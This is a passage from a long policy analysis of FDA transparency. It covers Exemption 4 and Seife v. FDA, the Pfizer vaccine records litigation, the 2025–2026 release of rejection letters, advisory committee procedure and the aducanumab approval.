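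An official who discloses either kind without legal authority risks prosecution. The Trade Secrets Act, which covers confidential business information as well as trade secrets, allows a prison sentence of up to a year and requires the official's removal from office. The drug statute separately bans revealing trade secrets, with up to a year in prison for a first offence. Officials rarely face personal consequences for withholding too much, so redacting is safer for them when they are unsure.

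For decades, courts generally asked whether releasing commercial information would cause "substantial" competitive harm or make it harder for the government to get such information in future. The Supreme Court rejected the requirement of substantial competitive harm in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked for the amounts that individual shops received through the food stamp programme, and the Court ruled for the businesses that wanted the figures kept private, as the ABA's *Trade Secret Case Law Report 2018* (2019) recounts.

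Under *Argus Leader*, information is confidential at least when its owner "customarily and actually" treats it as private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. Drug companies can easily meet this test because they restrict access to trial reports and make hospitals sign confidentiality agreements, and FDA's regulations provide the assurance.

But Congress had already added another condition for requests made after 30 June 2016. Under the FOIA Improvement Act, an agency may withhold exempt information only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law prohibits disclosure. The Supreme Court did not consider this condition because the newspaper had made its request before that date. An appeals court later considered it in a dispute over a drug for muscular dystrophy.

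### Seife v. FDA

In September 2016 FDA gave accelerated approval to Exondys 51, Sarepta Therapeutics' drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease that mostly affects boys. The two main studies involved the same twelve patients. Reviewers from five FDA offices unanimously recommended against approval because of deficiencies in the studies. Janet Woodcock, then head of the drug centre, overruled them, and the Commissioner upheld her decision.

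Charles Seife, a science writer and journalism professor, asked FDA for the records that December. After he sued, the two sides agreed to narrow the request to the narrative part of the clinical study reports (a sponsor's detailed accounts of its trials), plus protocols, statistical plans, tables and graphs. Each report ran to about 100 pages, with thousands more in attachments.

FDA produced about 45,000 pages between July and December 2017, redacting some after consulting Sarepta. Four categories remained in dispute, according to the Department of Justice's *Seife v. FDA* (2020): study procedures, study results, exploratory endpoints (extra measures the researchers were trying out) and unrelated adverse events. The trial court ruled for FDA and Sarepta in October 2020, and Seife appealed.

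In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), the government argued that Exemption 4 protected confidentiality itself. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit disagreed, because releasing confidential information always destroys its confidentiality, so the new condition would have no effect under that reading. The court held that the government must foresee harm to the company's commercial or financial interests, but it rejected Seife's argument that the government had to show a measurable loss in the information's economic value.

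Seife still lost. A Sarepta executive explained how rivals could use the information to design studies of similar drugs, compare their products with Exondys 51 or predict the company's next research. Peter Lurie, a former FDA official who gave evidence for Seife, conceded that the results had a "small incremental value to competitors", which the court treated as support for the company. The court also held that FOIA has no exception for cases where disclosure might benefit public health.

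Seife did not get the records, but his lawyers established a new principle. Companies that want redactions must now justify their claims of commercial harm, according to Perez's *First Amendment Clinics Win Battle Over 2016 FOIA Amendments Meaning* (2022). But the harm need not be "substantial", according to Crowell & Moring's *Second Circuit Holds FOIA Exemption 4 Still Requires Showing of "Competitive Harm"* (2022).

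This standard is easy to meet in the drug industry. The Second Circuit reasoned that anything that helped Sarepta's competitors would necessarily hurt Sarepta, and almost any unpublished trial result could help a competitor a little. In this case, the action package was more useful to the public than FOIA, because soon after the approval FDA had published the reviewers' objections and Woodcock's reasons for overruling them.

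### The Pfizer vaccine file

Seife's dispute was about what FDA could withhold. The main dispute over Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine was about how long FDA could take.

FDA approved the vaccine for people aged 16 and over on 23 August 2021. Four days later, the group Public Health and Medical Professionals for Transparency requested the records that become available when FDA licenses a biological product, including safety and effectiveness data, protocols, adverse reaction reports and correspondence. FDA refused to give the request priority, and the group sued in September.

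FDA proposed to release 500 pages a month and defended this as a fairly standard rate, according to Snopes' *Does FDA Want Until 2076 To Release Vaccine Data?* (2021). Staff have to check each page for exempt information before releasing it. The file was expected to contain 450,000 pages, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Public Health and Medical Professionals for Transparency v. FDA* (2023). At the proposed rate, FDA would have needed 75 years to release it all.

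Judge Mark Pittman ordered a much faster schedule in *Public Health and Medical Professionals for Transparency v. FDA* (2022). FDA had to produce more than 12,000 pages by the end of January 2022 and then 55,000 every 30 days, though it could redact exempt material. Fierce Pharma's *FDA must hit the gas on FOIA request* estimated that the release would take about eight months. In February, Pittman adjusted the schedule, with monthly releases of as many as 80,000 pages that summer.

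The file was far larger than expected. By the time FDA reported in December 2023 that it had finished, it had produced about 1.2 million pages. The following year, the group learned that FDA had left out the file on the vaccine's emergency use authorisation, the temporary permission under which Pfizer had supplied the vaccine before full approval. This file contained roughly another million pages.

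FDA argued that the emergency authorisation and the later approval were separate applications. Pittman rejected that argument in *Public Health and Medical Professionals for Transparency v. FDA* (2024), partly because FDA's press release had described how the approval built on the emergency data. He ordered FDA to produce the file by 30 June 2025.

FDA then asked for an indefinite delay. The office handling the requests had started with ten people and hired fourteen more, but FDA said each new hire needed two years of training. In *Public Health and Medical Professionals for Transparency v. FDA* (2025), Pittman replied that becoming an astronaut takes less time and kept the deadline.

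FDA's complaints about its workload were partly justified. In a second case, Pittman ordered FDA to speed up the release of records on Pfizer's vaccine for 12- to 15-year-olds and another company's vaccine for adults (Department of Justice, *Pub. Health & Med. Pros. for Transparency v. FDA*, 2023). FDA described the required rate as "many orders of magnitude greater" than any agency had faced (Department of Justice, *Child.'s Health Def. v. FDA*, 2024). That was an exaggeration if FDA meant the first Pfizer order, but the two cases together covered about 5.7 million pages.

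Other people had to wait. A judge in Washington paused part of another group's case because of the vaccine orders, according to the Department of Justice's *Informed Consent Action Network v. FDA* (2024). In July 2025, another judge there agreed that FDA faced an extraordinary workload, made worse by staff cuts. FDA had been required to produce 90,000 to 180,000 pages a month since July 2023, according to the Department of Justice's *Wright v. HHS* (2025).

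These costs arose partly because FDA waited for someone to request the records. It then had to work out, after approval, which parts of a huge confidential file the public could read. If FDA required sponsors to submit a public version with their applications, they would do much of that work and FDA would only have to check the redactions.

### The argument over secrecy

The main argument for keeping trial data secret is that they are expensive to produce. A sponsor may spend hundreds of millions of dollars on trials, many of which fail. If rivals could read the full results, they could copy a successful trial design, avoid a dose that failed or use the data to seek approval in a country that does not protect trial data. Competitors would benefit from trials they had not paid for, and fewer companies might want to go first.

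This argument is stronger for manufacturing processes than for trial results. A process can be valuable for decades, and publishing it would give rivals a direct advantage. If trial results are published, patents and periods of exclusivity still protect the sponsor from many American competitors. Sharing some results could also protect patients. If one company discovers that a type of drug damages the heart and the finding stays secret, another company may expose new patients to the same danger.

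Supporters also argue that sponsors will be more candid with reviewers in private. That may be true of early meetings, when a company is asking for advice and could decide to say less. The argument is weaker for the application itself, because the sponsor would have to report its unfavourable trials even if FDA later published them.

Independent researchers have found important problems by reading clinical study reports. A team working with Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, spent years obtaining the reports on Tamiflu, a flu drug that governments had stockpiled for a pandemic. In 2014 the team concluded that the drug shortened adults' symptoms by less than a day and that the trials did not show it reduced hospital admissions. Some other researchers disputed the team's conclusions about serious illness, but they too could now use the reports, which contained more evidence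 than the published articles.

The law professors Christopher Morten and Amy Kapczynski argued in *The Big Data Regulator, Rebooted* (2021) that FDA already has the power to disclose much more than it does. They said trial data are generally not the kind of trade secret that the drug statute protects. The Trade Secrets Act prohibits only disclosures that the law does not authorise, so FDA could authorise disclosure through a new regulation. It could also reduce the risk of free-riding by giving data to researchers who agreed not to use them commercially.

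Others are less sure how much FDA can do alone. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group that Lurie leads, wants FDA to explain why sponsors withdraw applications and to release the letters telling sponsors that their products are not approved. The group's *Toward Greater Transparency at FDA* (2025) advises changing the regulations and says Congress might need to change the statute too. Companies could also claim compensation if FDA published data it had promised to keep secret. The Supreme Court accepted a version of that argument for pesticide data in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), but it gave much less protection to data that companies submitted without such a promise. New disclosure rules would therefore be easier to defend for future applications than for old ones.

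### Europe and Canada

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) began publishing clinical reports from drug applications in October 2016. Companies propose redactions and the agency decides whether to accept them. Readers must agree not to use the reports to seek approval for their own products. The agency suspended most publication in 2018 as it prepared to move from London to Amsterdam because of Brexit, though it made an exception for COVID-19 products. It resumed in September 2023, starting with medicines containing new active substances, and planned to include more types of application from 2025.

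European courts have also been less willing than the Second Circuit to presume commercial harm. PTC Therapeutics, another maker of a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, sued to stop EMA from releasing a clinical study report to someone who had requested it. The agency had agreed to redact some passages, but PTC wanted the whole report kept secret. In January 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled for the agency, because PTC had not shown specifically how releasing the remaining passages would harm it.

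Canada changed its regulations in 2019 so that most clinical information in an application stops being confidential once Health Canada, its drug regulator, makes a final decision. Health Canada publishes information on refused drugs as well as approved ones, and accepts requests for information on older drugs and higher-risk devices. Companies can still keep confidential any information they did not use to support the application, and testing methods that only they use.

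FDA tried a voluntary version in 2018, asking sponsors to let it publish parts of their clinical study reports. Only one company took part, with a prostate cancer drug, and FDA ended the pilot in 2020. Sponsors had little reason to volunteer when competitors could keep their own reports confidential.

Companies have kept bringing new drugs to Europe and Canada, which counts against the strongest predictions that disclosure would reduce investment. But the United States is the most profitable drug market, so a company might accept disclosure elsewhere and still invest less if FDA required it too. EMA also suspended publication for a long time, so there is less experience to judge from than the policy's starting date suggests. And because neither regulator routinely publishes patient-level datasets along with its reports, neither has tested what would happen if outsiders could rerun a sponsor's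 analysis as FDA's statisticians do.

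## Publishing rejection letters, 2025 to 2026

Until 2025, the public usually learned that FDA had turned down a drug only if the company announced it. FDA explained its reasons in a complete response letter, which it normally kept confidential unless it later approved the drug. The company decided how much of the letter to share with investors, doctors and patients. If its press release left out the most serious problem, FDA's staff could not publicly correct it. Elizabeth Jungman, a former FDA chief of staff, said these press releases drove FDA workers "crazy", according to BioSpace's *FDA’s radical transparency policy for rejections runs into legal uncertainty*.

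### What companies left out

Peter Lurie, then an FDA associate commissioner, and five FDA colleagues compared the letters with the press releases in a study published in the *BMJ* in 2015. The study covered the 61 applications that received their first complete response letter from FDA's drug centre between August 2008 and June 2013. Lurie and his colleagues divided each letter into separate statements of what was wrong, sorted these by subject, and checked whether the company's press release covered the same issues, even in different words.

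Gaffney (2015), in *FDA Researchers Make Case for More Transparency When Drugs are Rejected*, reported the main results:

| | In FDA's letters | Matched in press releases |
|---|---|---|
| All statements | 687 | 93 (14%) |
| Statements about efficacy | 191 | 30 (16%) |
| Statements about safety | 150 | 22 (15%) |
| Letters calling for a new trial for safety or efficacy | 32 | 19 (59%) |
| Letters reporting higher death rates in treated patients | 7 | 1 |

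Companies issued no press release for 11 of the 61 letters. For another 13, the press release matched none of the FDA's statements.

When FDA began publishing letters in July 2025, it cited this study and said that sponsors had avoided mentioning 85 percent of its safety and efficacy concerns when they announced a refusal. Press releases matched only 52 of the 341 statements on those subjects, so 85 percent were indeed missing. But the 341 include statements from letters that companies never announced, so the companies that did issue press releases probably omitted somewhat less than that.

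FDA also said that companies failed to disclose its calls for a new trial about 40 percent of the time. That agrees with the study, in which companies issued no press release or left out the call for a new trial in 13 of 32 cases. But the study's figure covers only press releases, and some companies told investors more in their filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission. FDA went beyond the evidence when it said that sponsors "often misrepresent" its reasons, because Lurie's team had counted omissions, not false statements.

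Kurt Karst and Josephine Torrente, lawyers at a firm that advises drug companies, called the statistics "largely uninformative" in *Chipping Away at FOIA Exemptions* (2015), partly because the researchers had not established how many of the omitted reasons were important. This criticism is fair for the 14 percent, where a minor problem counted as much as a failed trial. It is much weaker for the calls for new trials, which can delay a drug by years, and for the higher death rates.

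Companies disclosed even less when FDA refused to review an application. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) found that applicants had announced only 16 of 103 such refusals. They had disclosed 35 of FDA's 644 reasons for refusing, although most of the 644 concerned scientific deficiencies.

FDA publishes its reviews only after approval, so this practice did not cover most of the applications in Lurie's study. FDA had later approved 25 of the 61, according to figures reproduced by Pink Sheet (2015). Companies had withdrawn the other 36 or were still seeking approval for them.

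In 2010 FDA's transparency task force proposed publishing each rejection letter when FDA issued it, and the agency took public comments. Companies objected that the letters contained confidential business information, and FDA did not go ahead. Scott Gottlieb, who became Commissioner in 2017, favoured publication at his confirmation hearing but later decided against it. Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response* quotes him as saying that the obstacle was the staff time needed to redact the letters, not industry opposition.

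### From 200 letters to a pause

In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 rejection letters for applications submitted between 2020 and 2024. It had since approved all the products, and many of the letters were already public in some form, according to Debevoise's *FDA’s Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters (“CRLs”)* (2026). The release mainly let anyone search them in one place.

That September, FDA went much further, releasing 89 letters about applications that were still pending or that companies had withdrawn. It also promised to publish new letters promptly after sending them, along with older letters about abandoned applications. FDA would remove trade secrets, confidential commercial information and personal details, but leave in the companies' names.

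Investors mostly welcomed the change. Ritu Baral, an analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen, told BioSpace that it would bring some accountability to smaller companies with inexperienced managers. Debevoise, a law firm, warned companies that shareholders and regulators could now compare their statements with FDA's letters and use any discrepancy in court. A company could therefore face legal action over a misleading press release even if FDA never criticised the release.

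On 20 April 2026 the law firm Covington & Burling filed a citizen petition on behalf of a drug company it did not name. The company called FDA's release of rejection letters unlawful and asked the agency to stop immediately. At a minimum, it wanted FDA to give companies notice and a chance to object before publishing their letters.

FDA stopped posting new letters that month without announcing it. The Department of Health and Human Services, FDA's parent department, confirmed the pause to Fierce Biotech in July. A few days later, on 10 July, FDA posted 14 more letters. According to Fierce Biotech, the oldest concerned a refusal on 23 April, one day after the latest refusal posted before the pause.

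The department then said that FDA had lifted the pause and would continue to publish letters. A spokesperson said in Fierce Biotech's *FDA plans to release more drug rejection letters as controversial policy resumes* that FDA had used the pause to strengthen its procedures for reviewing and redacting them. Arnold & Porter's *Root Causes Updates And Insights On Quality And Inspections* (2026) reports that FDA also released a Transparency Roadmap on 2 October, which included wider public access to inspection records. But on 12 November Liu reported that FDA appeared to have paused publishing rejection letters again.

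### The planned rule

While it was publishing complete response letters, FDA asked Congress, in its fiscal year 2027 budget request, for explicit permission to disclose information about the safety and efficacy deficiencies they describe. The request did not clearly cover manufacturing problems, which are sometimes the only reason FDA refuses approval.

FDA also said in the government's July 2026 agenda of forthcoming rules that it planned to change its regulations to end the presumption that an application's existence is confidential commercial information. It would still redact trade secrets and other confidential details from the letters, according to *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads* (Eglovitch, 2026).

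The agenda gave a target of October 2026 for publishing the proposed rule, though some news reports described it as already proposed. Agencies often miss such dates, sometimes by years. The agenda entry is the last confirmed step, and it did not change the law. Once published, the proposal would not take effect until FDA issued a final rule. In the entry, FDA mentioned a "good cause finding", which could let it skip the comment period, but it still listed the measure as a proposed rule.

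The policy had also lost its main supporter when Makary, who introduced it, left FDA in May 2026.

### The Lykos and Capricor letters

In August 2024, FDA refused to let Lykos Therapeutics sell MDMA, the illegal drug known as ecstasy, for use with talking therapy in people with post-traumatic stress disorder. Lykos announced the refusal and said FDA had asked for another phase 3 trial. It argued that it could answer many of FDA's concerns with existing data or further work after approval, and said the concerns resembled those raised at a public advisory committee meeting that June.

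Lykos's announcement was more candid than many in Lurie's study, because it disclosed the request for a trial. But investors could not tell from it exactly which problems the new trial would have to fix. FDA's letter, which the agency published the following year, gave more detail. FDA questioned how long the benefit lasted and objected that the trials had not properly recorded effects such as euphoria, which staff had regarded as favourable. FDA needed that information to judge whether people might abuse the drug.

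Fierce Biotech reported that the anonymous company cited the Lykos letter in its petition as one from which FDA had failed to redact material information. The company also cited a letter to Stealth BioTherapeutics. It complained more generally that FDA had revealed weaknesses in companies' trial designs and the measures they used. It said a letter to Immedica Pharma gave competitors "a roadmap" to approval.

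A company planning its own trial of a psychedelic drug could learn from the Lykos letter that it should record euphoria and follow patients for longer. But FDA's reviewers had already raised both issues in public in June 2024, so redacting them from the letter would have protected little. The petitioner's argument is stronger when FDA has not discussed an application in public and the letter is a competitor's first chance to learn what went wrong.

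The 89 letters that FDA released in September 2025 included one refusing to approve Capricor Therapeutics' cell therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. Capricor said that FDA had not warned it before publishing the letter and had misinterpreted its data on whether the treatment worked.

The FDA writes these letters for applicants who already know the trials and have spent months discussing them with reviewers. It doesn't have to include the applicant's side, so an outsider who reads only the letter may not know that the company has a serious answer. Capricor could publish a reply, but without the trial data outsiders could not easily decide who was right. They were still better able to judge than before 2025, when they might have heard only from Capricor.

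### Whether FDA may publish the letters

The simplest legal objection is that FDA's own regulations forbid the agency to reveal the existence of an unapproved application unless it is already public. According to *CRL Release Update* (Dickos and Butler, 2026), the petitioner's lawyers examined 127 letters about unapproved applications in FDA's database and found at least 36 for which nobody had previously disclosed or acknowledged the application. In those cases, publishing even a heavily redacted letter would reveal that the application exists, because FDA leaves in the names of the company and the product.

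Jungman, now a partner at a law firm, said that publishing certain letters was "just not legal" and that FDA had decided against it while she worked there, partly for this reason. Lurie and his colleagues favoured disclosure, but they too had written in 2015 that FDA would probably need to change its regulations before it could publish the letters itself.

The dispute over the other 91 letters is mainly about information FDA did not redact. The petitioner said that almost half of all the letters released included substantive information about deficiencies. It argued that disclosing confidential information broke the Freedom of Information Act, the Trade Secrets Act and FDA's regulations. It also warned that releasing any trade secret would be an unconstitutional taking of private property.

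FDA's stated reason for publishing the letters helped the petitioner. FDA said they would help drug developers avoid common mistakes, and the petitioner replied that this meant helping competitors at the applicant's expense. In *Seife*, the Second Circuit had accepted that even a small benefit to competitors could harm a company commercially, and FDA had sided with the company. FDA would now have to explain why a description of a failed trial is less sensitive than the trial results it fought to withhold.

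The petitioner's other main argument was procedural. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency that changes its policy must acknowledge the change, give reasons and consider people who relied on the old policy. The petitioner said FDA had done none of this. Publishing the letters was a general policy, unlike a decision on a single drug, and it conflicted with a regulation that FDA could ordinarily change only after taking comments. BioSpace's *FDA freezes CRL trove as ‘radical transparency’ push hits speedbump* reported that Eva Temkin, a former FDA lawyer now in private practice, pointed out the irony that FDA had forced transparency on companies "without transparent process".

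The FDA cited Executive Order 14303 as its legal justification. In that order, the President told agencies to release scientific information likely to affect important public policies or private decisions. An executive order can direct how an agency uses its discretion, but it cannot override a statute or amend a regulation.

FDA's supporters have a better argument about the contents of the letters. The 2010 task force thought that much of the information in drug applications was neither a trade secret nor confidential commercial information under FDA's definitions. FDA could argue that a statement such as "this trial was too short" is its own judgment, not the company's property. According to Debevoise, FDA has also redacted manufacturing details much more heavily than clinical ones, which is consistent with the stronger case for keeping manufacturing processes secret. But this argument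 does not justify disclosing the 36 applications whose existence was secret. The planned rule would address those applications, though Peter Dickos told BioSpace that it might not resolve the disputes over contents.

When Dickos and Butler wrote in late April 2026, the industry had not begun the litigation they had expected. They thought other companies could easily turn the petition into a lawsuit. FDA had until 17 October to respond to the petition.

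### Notice, deadlines and summaries

At a minimum, the petitioner demanded that FDA notify a company before publishing a letter and give it ten days to object. If FDA went ahead anyway, it would have to explain why in writing. FDA already follows a similar procedure when someone requests records that may contain confidential information, and it gives the company a few days to seek a court order before releasing them.

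Notice would prevent some mistakes, because a company knows better than FDA's redaction staff which facts its competitors lack. It would also help companies sue before publication, when a court could still keep the information secret. But Dickos and Butler noted that a company trying to hide the existence of its application might reveal it by suing. They also doubted the petitioner's claim that notice would save FDA work, since FDA would still have to propose the redactions and then argue about them.

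Gabriela Lenarczyk of the University of Copenhagen and her co-authors proposed a fuller system in the *Journal of Law and the Biosciences* in 2026. According to *Experts propose suggestions to improve transparency of FDA complete response letters* (Craven, 2026), FDA would commit to publishing each letter within a fixed time and adopt written standards for redaction. Companies would identify the exact lines they wanted removed and justify each redaction, as they do in Europe, and FDA would make the final decision.

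A ten-day objection period would protect companies but would not, by itself, make FDA publish anything. A publication deadline would make it harder for FDA to let publication lapse without announcing a change, as it did in April 2026. FDA could adopt both. If it sent a company its proposed redactions with the letter, it could allow ten days for objections and a week for its own decision, and still publish within a month.

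Lenarczyk's group also wanted FDA to write a short, neutral summary whenever redactions made a letter unreadable. The European Medicines Agency usually publishes an assessment report or a set of questions and answers when it refuses a medicine or a company withdraws an application. Outsiders can follow these documents more easily than FDA's letters, which are more detailed but written for the applicant. A summary could also note where the company disagreed, which would partly address Capricor's complaint.

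The FDA would need staff for this work, and it was already short of them. Lenarczyk thought that deadlines and summaries were mostly a matter of organisation and resources, while older letters would take more effort. She suggested starting with a pilot covering the most prominent original applications. Requiring companies to justify their redactions line by line would shift some of the work to them and might discourage them from trying to black out whole pages.

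Even with better procedures and careful redaction of the letter, FDA would need the company's consent, a change to its regulations, or new authority from Congress to reveal an application that those regulations still treat as secret.

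## Advisory committees as a partial public window

An advisory committee is a panel of outside experts that discusses an application and gives FDA a non-binding recommendation. It usually meets in public, and its meeting is the main chance for outsiders to see some of the evidence and speak about it before FDA decides. A rejection letter also shows the public what FDA thought of a drug, but only after the decision.

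### When FDA has to consult a committee

Section 355 of the U.S. Code requires FDA to refer certain new products to an advisory committee before approving them, or to summarise its reasons for not doing so in the action letter that announces its decision. The requirement covers drugs with a new active moiety (the part of the molecule responsible for its effect) and biological products with a new active ingredient. It applies only to approvals, so FDA can refuse one of these products without consulting a committee or explaining why it didn't.

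FDA can always skip the committee and explain why instead. The explanation, often only a sentence or two, comes with the approval, when it is too late for anyone to ask for a meeting. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier study, which found that the share of new drug approvals for which FDA first consulted a committee fell from more than half in 2010 to 6 percent in 2021. FDA now usually gives an explanation instead of holding a meeting.

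In most other cases, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Scope* lets the Commissioner decide whether a committee hearing would be in the public interest. In draft guidance from 2008, FDA told its staff to consider how much interest a matter had drawn from the public, how controversial it was and whether it called for special expertise. A drug's sponsor can ask for a committee meeting but, unlike the sponsor of a high-risk device, generally has no right to one. Patients and outside scientists have no right to one either.

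The Code of Federal Regulations' *Meetings of an advisory committee* requires an FDA employee to call or approve every advisory committee meeting, approve its agenda and attend.

### Choosing the members

The FDA has standing committees for different fields, such as cancer drugs and painkillers. Permanent members generally serve for several years, while temporary voting members join particular meetings for their expertise (Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*). A committee reviewing a drug for a rare cancer may need several temporary members, because few of its permanent members will have treated the disease. Most voting members are physicians, scientists or statisticians, but patients and consumers have representatives too. Drug committees also have an industry representative, who can speak but not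 vote.

Before each meeting, members report their financial interests to FDA. Federal law bars them from taking part in a matter that would affect their own finances unless FDA grants a waiver. FDA's *Procedures for Evaluating Appearance Issues and Granting Authorizations for Participation* (2016), a draft guidance, covers less direct connections that might make people doubt a member's impartiality. In those cases, FDA weighs the government's interest in having the member take part against the concern that a reasonable person might question the agency's integrity.

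Strict screening can exclude the doctors who know a new treatment best, because they have often worked on its trials. In April 2025 Commissioner Marty Makary limited the role of drug company employees on committees, saying this would reduce conflicts of interest. Since industry representatives on drug committees had no vote, the change was likely to affect the discussion more than the result.

### The briefing documents

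About 55 business days before a meeting, FDA tells the sponsor that a committee will discuss its product and what the discussion will focus on. The sponsor and FDA usually each prepare a briefing document. The sponsor argues for its drug, and FDA's reviewers describe what they found and where they disagree.

The public can read these documents because of the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, which opened the work of government advisory panels to outsiders. FDA's *Disclosure of Materials Provided to Advisory Committees* (1999) interprets the act as requiring FDA to make committee members' materials public by the time of an open meeting whenever practicable, except for anything it may withhold under the Freedom of Information Act.

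According to FDA's *Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008), the agency generally releases summaries of safety and effectiveness data, trial protocols, statistical analyses and proposed labelling, unless the sponsor shows that disclosure would probably cause it substantial competitive harm. FDA generally removes raw data, manufacturing details and product formulas that are not on the label. It acknowledges that some of what it releases might have been confidential commercial information at an earlier stage, but the committee could hardly discuss the drug in public without that information.

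In the earlier example of a trial with many dropouts, the FDA's document could show that the drug's apparent advantage shrank from about 15 percentage points to 2 when the statistician counted everyone. Outsiders would learn of the problem months before a decision, though they still could not repeat the calculation.

FDA aims to post the documents at least two full business days before the meeting, so an outside statistician might have only two days to read them. Committee members receive unredacted copies, but FDA instructs them not to discuss the redacted passages in open session. A member might therefore vote partly on the basis of information that the audience hasn't seen and the member isn't allowed to mention.

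### The meeting

At a typical meeting, the sponsor presents its case, FDA's reviewers respond, and committee members question both. Members of the public then speak at the open public hearing. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, this hearing lasts at least an hour unless the speakers finish sooner, and the chairperson can extend it.

Anyone who wants a guaranteed speaking slot must ask beforehand, and FDA decides how long each person gets. If 20 people share the minimum hour equally, each has three minutes. FDA can also require people with common interests to make a joint presentation. According to FDA (2013), patients, doctors, advocacy groups and even rival companies may speak, but the sponsor may not use this time.

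Speakers may comment on what others have said, but only committee members may question a speaker, and a speaker may question a member only with that member's permission. An outside statistician, for example, can point out a flaw in the trial but cannot require the sponsor's experts to answer. Patients often describe how badly they need a treatment, and some have had their travel paid by the sponsor or by a group it funds. The chairperson asks speakers to disclose such ties, but they can decline and still speak.

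After the hearing, the committee discusses the FDA's questions and usually votes. Members normally vote at the same time, so that early votes don't sway later ones, and then explain their votes one by one. The majority decides the committee's recommendation, and any voting member can file a separate report.

FDA words the question that committee members vote on, and the wording can affect the answer. A member may think a drug probably works but still vote no if asked whether one trial provides strong evidence. Daval and colleagues found that the wording of FDA's questions about approval varied widely. For three cancer drugs, FDA asked whether to defer the decision until more trial results were available. Members said yes each time, but FDA approved two of the drugs before those results arrived.

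By law, the responsible FDA official must review the committee's advice within 90 days and notify the affected parties of the decision, or explain why there isn't one yet. The FDA must also document the reasons for its final decision. It does not have to follow the advice or rebut it point by point.

### Comments without a duty to answer

People can also write to the committee through FDA's Designated Federal Officer, the employee who manages the committee, under the Code of Federal Regulations. FDA usually also opens an online docket for the meeting and gives members the comments that arrive by a certain date. That date often falls a week or more before FDA posts the briefing documents, so people who comment in time have not seen the evidence the members will discuss.

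The submissions become part of the record on which the committee may base its advice, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Administrative record of a public hearing before an advisory committee*. But this is much weaker than notice and comment:

| | Notice and comment on a regulation | Advisory committee on a drug |
|---|---|---|
| When it happens | For every regulation, with some exceptions | Usually when FDA chooses |
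| What the public can read | The proposal, the reasons for it and the information behind it | Redacted briefing documents |
| Time to read it | Normally 60 days | Sometimes two business days |
| Who considers the comments | FDA, which makes the decision | Mainly outside advisers, who do not |
| FDA's duty to answer | It must respond to each type of comment | None |

The committee can also meet in private. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Portions of advisory committee meetings* allows a closed session if members need to see data that FDA may not disclose, and another for deliberations if the Commissioner approves. Members may later discuss a closed session, but they may not attribute views to individuals or reveal the vote count, and FDA can forbid them to discuss a particular matter.

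Closed sessions account for little of what the public misses. Of the 409 meetings that Daval's team studied, only two were so completely closed that the researchers could not identify the topic. Much more stays hidden because it never reaches the committee's agenda, including most correspondence between FDA and the sponsor, the factory inspections and the final negotiation over the label.

### How often FDA follows the vote

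Daval's team examined every meeting of FDA's human drug committees from 2010 to 2021, apart from two on controlled substances. They compared each majority vote with what FDA had done by 30 November 2022. After leaving out ties, votes that a later meeting had replaced and a few that they could not classify, they had 298 votes to compare:

| Subject of the vote | FDA's action matched the vote |
|---|---|
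| First approval of a drug | 182 of 207 (88%) |
| New use for an approved drug | 51 of 57 (89%) |
| Safety action, such as a new warning | 23 of 26 (88%) |
| Withdrawal of an accelerated approval | 6 of 8 (75%) |
| All votes | 262 of 298 (88%) |

The FDA was more likely to depart from a negative vote than from a positive one. It eventually approved 142 of the 147 drugs that committees had supported and 20 of the 60 they had opposed. But it seldom overruled a negative vote quickly, and one year after the vote it had approved only 8 of 66 such drugs. Among approved drugs, the median wait was 74 days after a positive vote and 700 days after a negative one, by which time the sponsor might have run another trial.

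In those cases FDA may have had good reasons to change course, but the public rarely saw a committee examine the new evidence. FDA held second meetings on only eight drugs in the period, six of which lost the first vote and won the second.

The 88 percent figure does not show how much influence committees have. Daval and colleagues point out that the FDA may find its advisers persuasive, the advisers may anticipate what the agency was already going to do, or the agency may arrange the meeting to favour the answer it wants. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know what FDA staff intended before each meeting, which the agency does not normally publish.

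The number of meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in both 2020 and 2021. Meetings with a vote on a first approval fell from 26 to 8. Daval's team suggested that FDA might be choosing its cases more carefully, trying to save work, or relying more on its own reviewers. A later review, *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, concludes from the same study that FDA avoids second meetings to protect its reputation. That could be true, but Daval's team counted meetings and votes and did not investigate FDA's motives.

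### Aducanumab

The best-known dispute between the FDA and an advisory committee concerned aducanumab, Biogen's antibody for Alzheimer's disease. The drug removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. Biogen tested it in two large, identically designed trials and stopped both in March 2019, after an early analysis suggested they would fail. Later that year, a larger set of data showed that patients on the high dose had declined somewhat more slowly than those on placebo in one trial but not the other. Biogen decided to apply for approval.

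The committee met on 6 November 2020. FDA and Biogen had written a joint briefing document instead of the usual separate ones, and in it FDA's clinical reviewers strongly supported the drug. An FDA statistician disagreed in a review that appeared in an appendix. FDA asked the committee whether the successful trial, viewed on its own, provided strong evidence that the drug worked. One member said yes, eight said no and two were uncertain. FDA then asked whether it was reasonable to treat that trial as the main evidence of effectiveness, given everything else the members had seen. Nobody said yes, ten said no and one was uncertain.

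On 7 June 2021 FDA approved the drug anyway, under the name Aduhelm. FDA granted accelerated approval because it judged that removing amyloid was reasonably likely to help patients. At the November meeting, FDA had told the committee that it was not using amyloid as a substitute for evidence of benefit. The committee therefore never voted on the argument FDA eventually relied on, and outsiders had no chance to respond to it at the hearing.

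Three members, Joel Perlmutter, David Knopman and Aaron Kesselheim, resigned within days. Knopman had not taken part in the November meeting because he had worked on one of the trials. Kesselheim called the approval probably the worst in recent American history. He is also one of four authors on the study by Daval and colleagues, so his views may have influenced its criticism of FDA, though anyone can check its counts against public records.

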